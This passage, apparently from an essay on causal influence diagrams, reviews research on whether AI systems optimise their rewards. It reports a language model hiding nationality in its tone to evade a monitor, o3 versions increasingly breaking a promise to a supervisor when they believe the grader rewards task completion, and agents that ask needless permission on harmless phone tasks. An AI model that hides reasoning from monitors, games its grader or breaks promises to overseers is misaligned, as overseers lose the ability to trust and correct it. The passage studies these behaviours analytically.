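In one loan experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. A system that optimised its reward would have mentioned it openly, but the model kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which affected which outputs it tried.

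A network can also act in line with its reward throughout training and depart from it later, like the game-playing program that ran past the coin. In the theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that Thorstad discusses, a reward function fits the training data and favours shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of some other new outcome gives a second reward function that fits the data equally well, so someone drawing the diagram can't choose between the two from the training data alone.

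Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to compare two candidates for what a language model pursues. A model might aim at what its users or developers want, or at what the automated grader rewards in training. While these coincide, its behaviour is the same either way. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The experiment on honesty went as follows:

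1. They wrote thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the roles are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise means failing the task.
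4. They counted how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence on these choices also grew, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The method resembles the experiments Kenton and colleagues use to find a system's utility, except that the researchers changed only what the model believed about the grader, not the grader itself.

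On this evidence, a diagram with the grader's score as the utility fits the late versions better than the early ones. If so, optimality can increase during training, and as it does, the incentives in the diagram, including any to tamper with the grader, predict behaviour better. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

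### Good optimisation of a bad cost

A system can also optimise exactly the objective in its diagram when that objective poorly matches what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove how badly this can go with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example could describe a planner that manages a musician's diary. The musician waits about 100 days for a booking, rehearses for a day and then plays a concert. Waiting is worth 0 points, a day of rehearsal −1 and the concert 20. The musician could also keep rehearsing and never play.

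Suppose the planner learns its objective from people's choices between short clips. People prefer a clip of rehearsing to one of waiting because a rehearsal leads to a concert. The usual learning method assumes that they like what is in the clip, so it might give rehearsal 1 point and get everything else right. Under the learned scores, endless rehearsal averages 1 point a day, while the normal cycle averages (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.2. The planner therefore keeps the musician rehearsing forever. The true value of endless rehearsal is −1 a day, the lowest average possible, compared with (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19, for the normal cycle.

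The diagram would predict this planner's behaviour perfectly, and the behaviour would surprise its designers only if they had mislabelled the cost node as "what the musician wants". LeCun's formula, as written, could produce a similar mistake, because it adds the critic's estimate of later costs at every predicted step. A state that merely leads to a good state then counts as good each time the plan passes through it. Using the critic only for the last predicted state avoids this.

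### Written costs, critics and policies

A planner with a written cost function fits the assumption of optimality better than a language model does, because the planner uses that function to choose its actions. A language model's reward shapes its weights during training but isn't used to choose its words afterwards, so changing the reward function after training doesn't affect the model's behavior. When an operator gives the robot arm a new goal photograph, however, the planner uses it in the next search.

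Engineers can also measure how far a planner falls short of the assumption by comparing its chosen plan's cost with that of a known solution, and its predicted state with the real one. There is no comparably direct way to check a language model's goals, which is why Højmark and colleagues needed such elaborate methods.

A learned critic moves part of the cost back into a trained network. *TRAP* (2026) describes two systems, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, that evaluate imagined futures by predicted rewards and values. TD-MPC2 searches through these futures when it acts. Its engineers can see the total that the search optimises, but part of that total is a network's estimate of later rewards. The estimate may reflect how the system behaved when it collected its data, or past successes at tampering. The diagram then needs the critic's output as the cost, and how closely that output matches the cost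 the designers wrote is an open question.

A learned policy weakens the assumption further. DreamerV3 uses its imagined futures to train a policy, which then chooses the actions. LeCun's reactive mode works the same way. If the operator changes the cost, such a policy will keep acting on the old one until someone retrains it. If the system still has its world model, engineers can at least run a full search from the same state and check whether it selects the same action as the policy.

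### Language models that draw their own diagrams

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the diagrams differently in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*. Before a language model acts on a phone or runs code, it uses a set of software functions to draw a causal influence diagram of its task. The researchers turn the diagram into text and add it to the model's instructions. The model reasons about the consequences of its options, acts, and updates the diagram as it learns more.

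On 4,050 cases of risky code, GPT-4o refused 18% with a basic prompt, 31% with a safety prompt and 47% with a diagram. The harmful code achieved its purpose in 70%, 54% and 42% of cases, respectively. The gains were smaller on a benchmark of openly harmful requests. On harmless phone tasks, success fell by up to 14% for some models, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

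These results are useful for safety but don't test the incentive theorems. The software checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but not for wrong arrows. The model also chooses the utility nodes itself, typically naming them "helpfulness" and "safety" or similar, and there is no evidence that it optimises either. The diagram may help only because drawing it makes the model reason about consequences before it acts. To test the theorems, the researchers would have to cut a causal path in the task itself and see whether the model stopped acting to influence the variable on that path, regardless of the diagram it had drawn.
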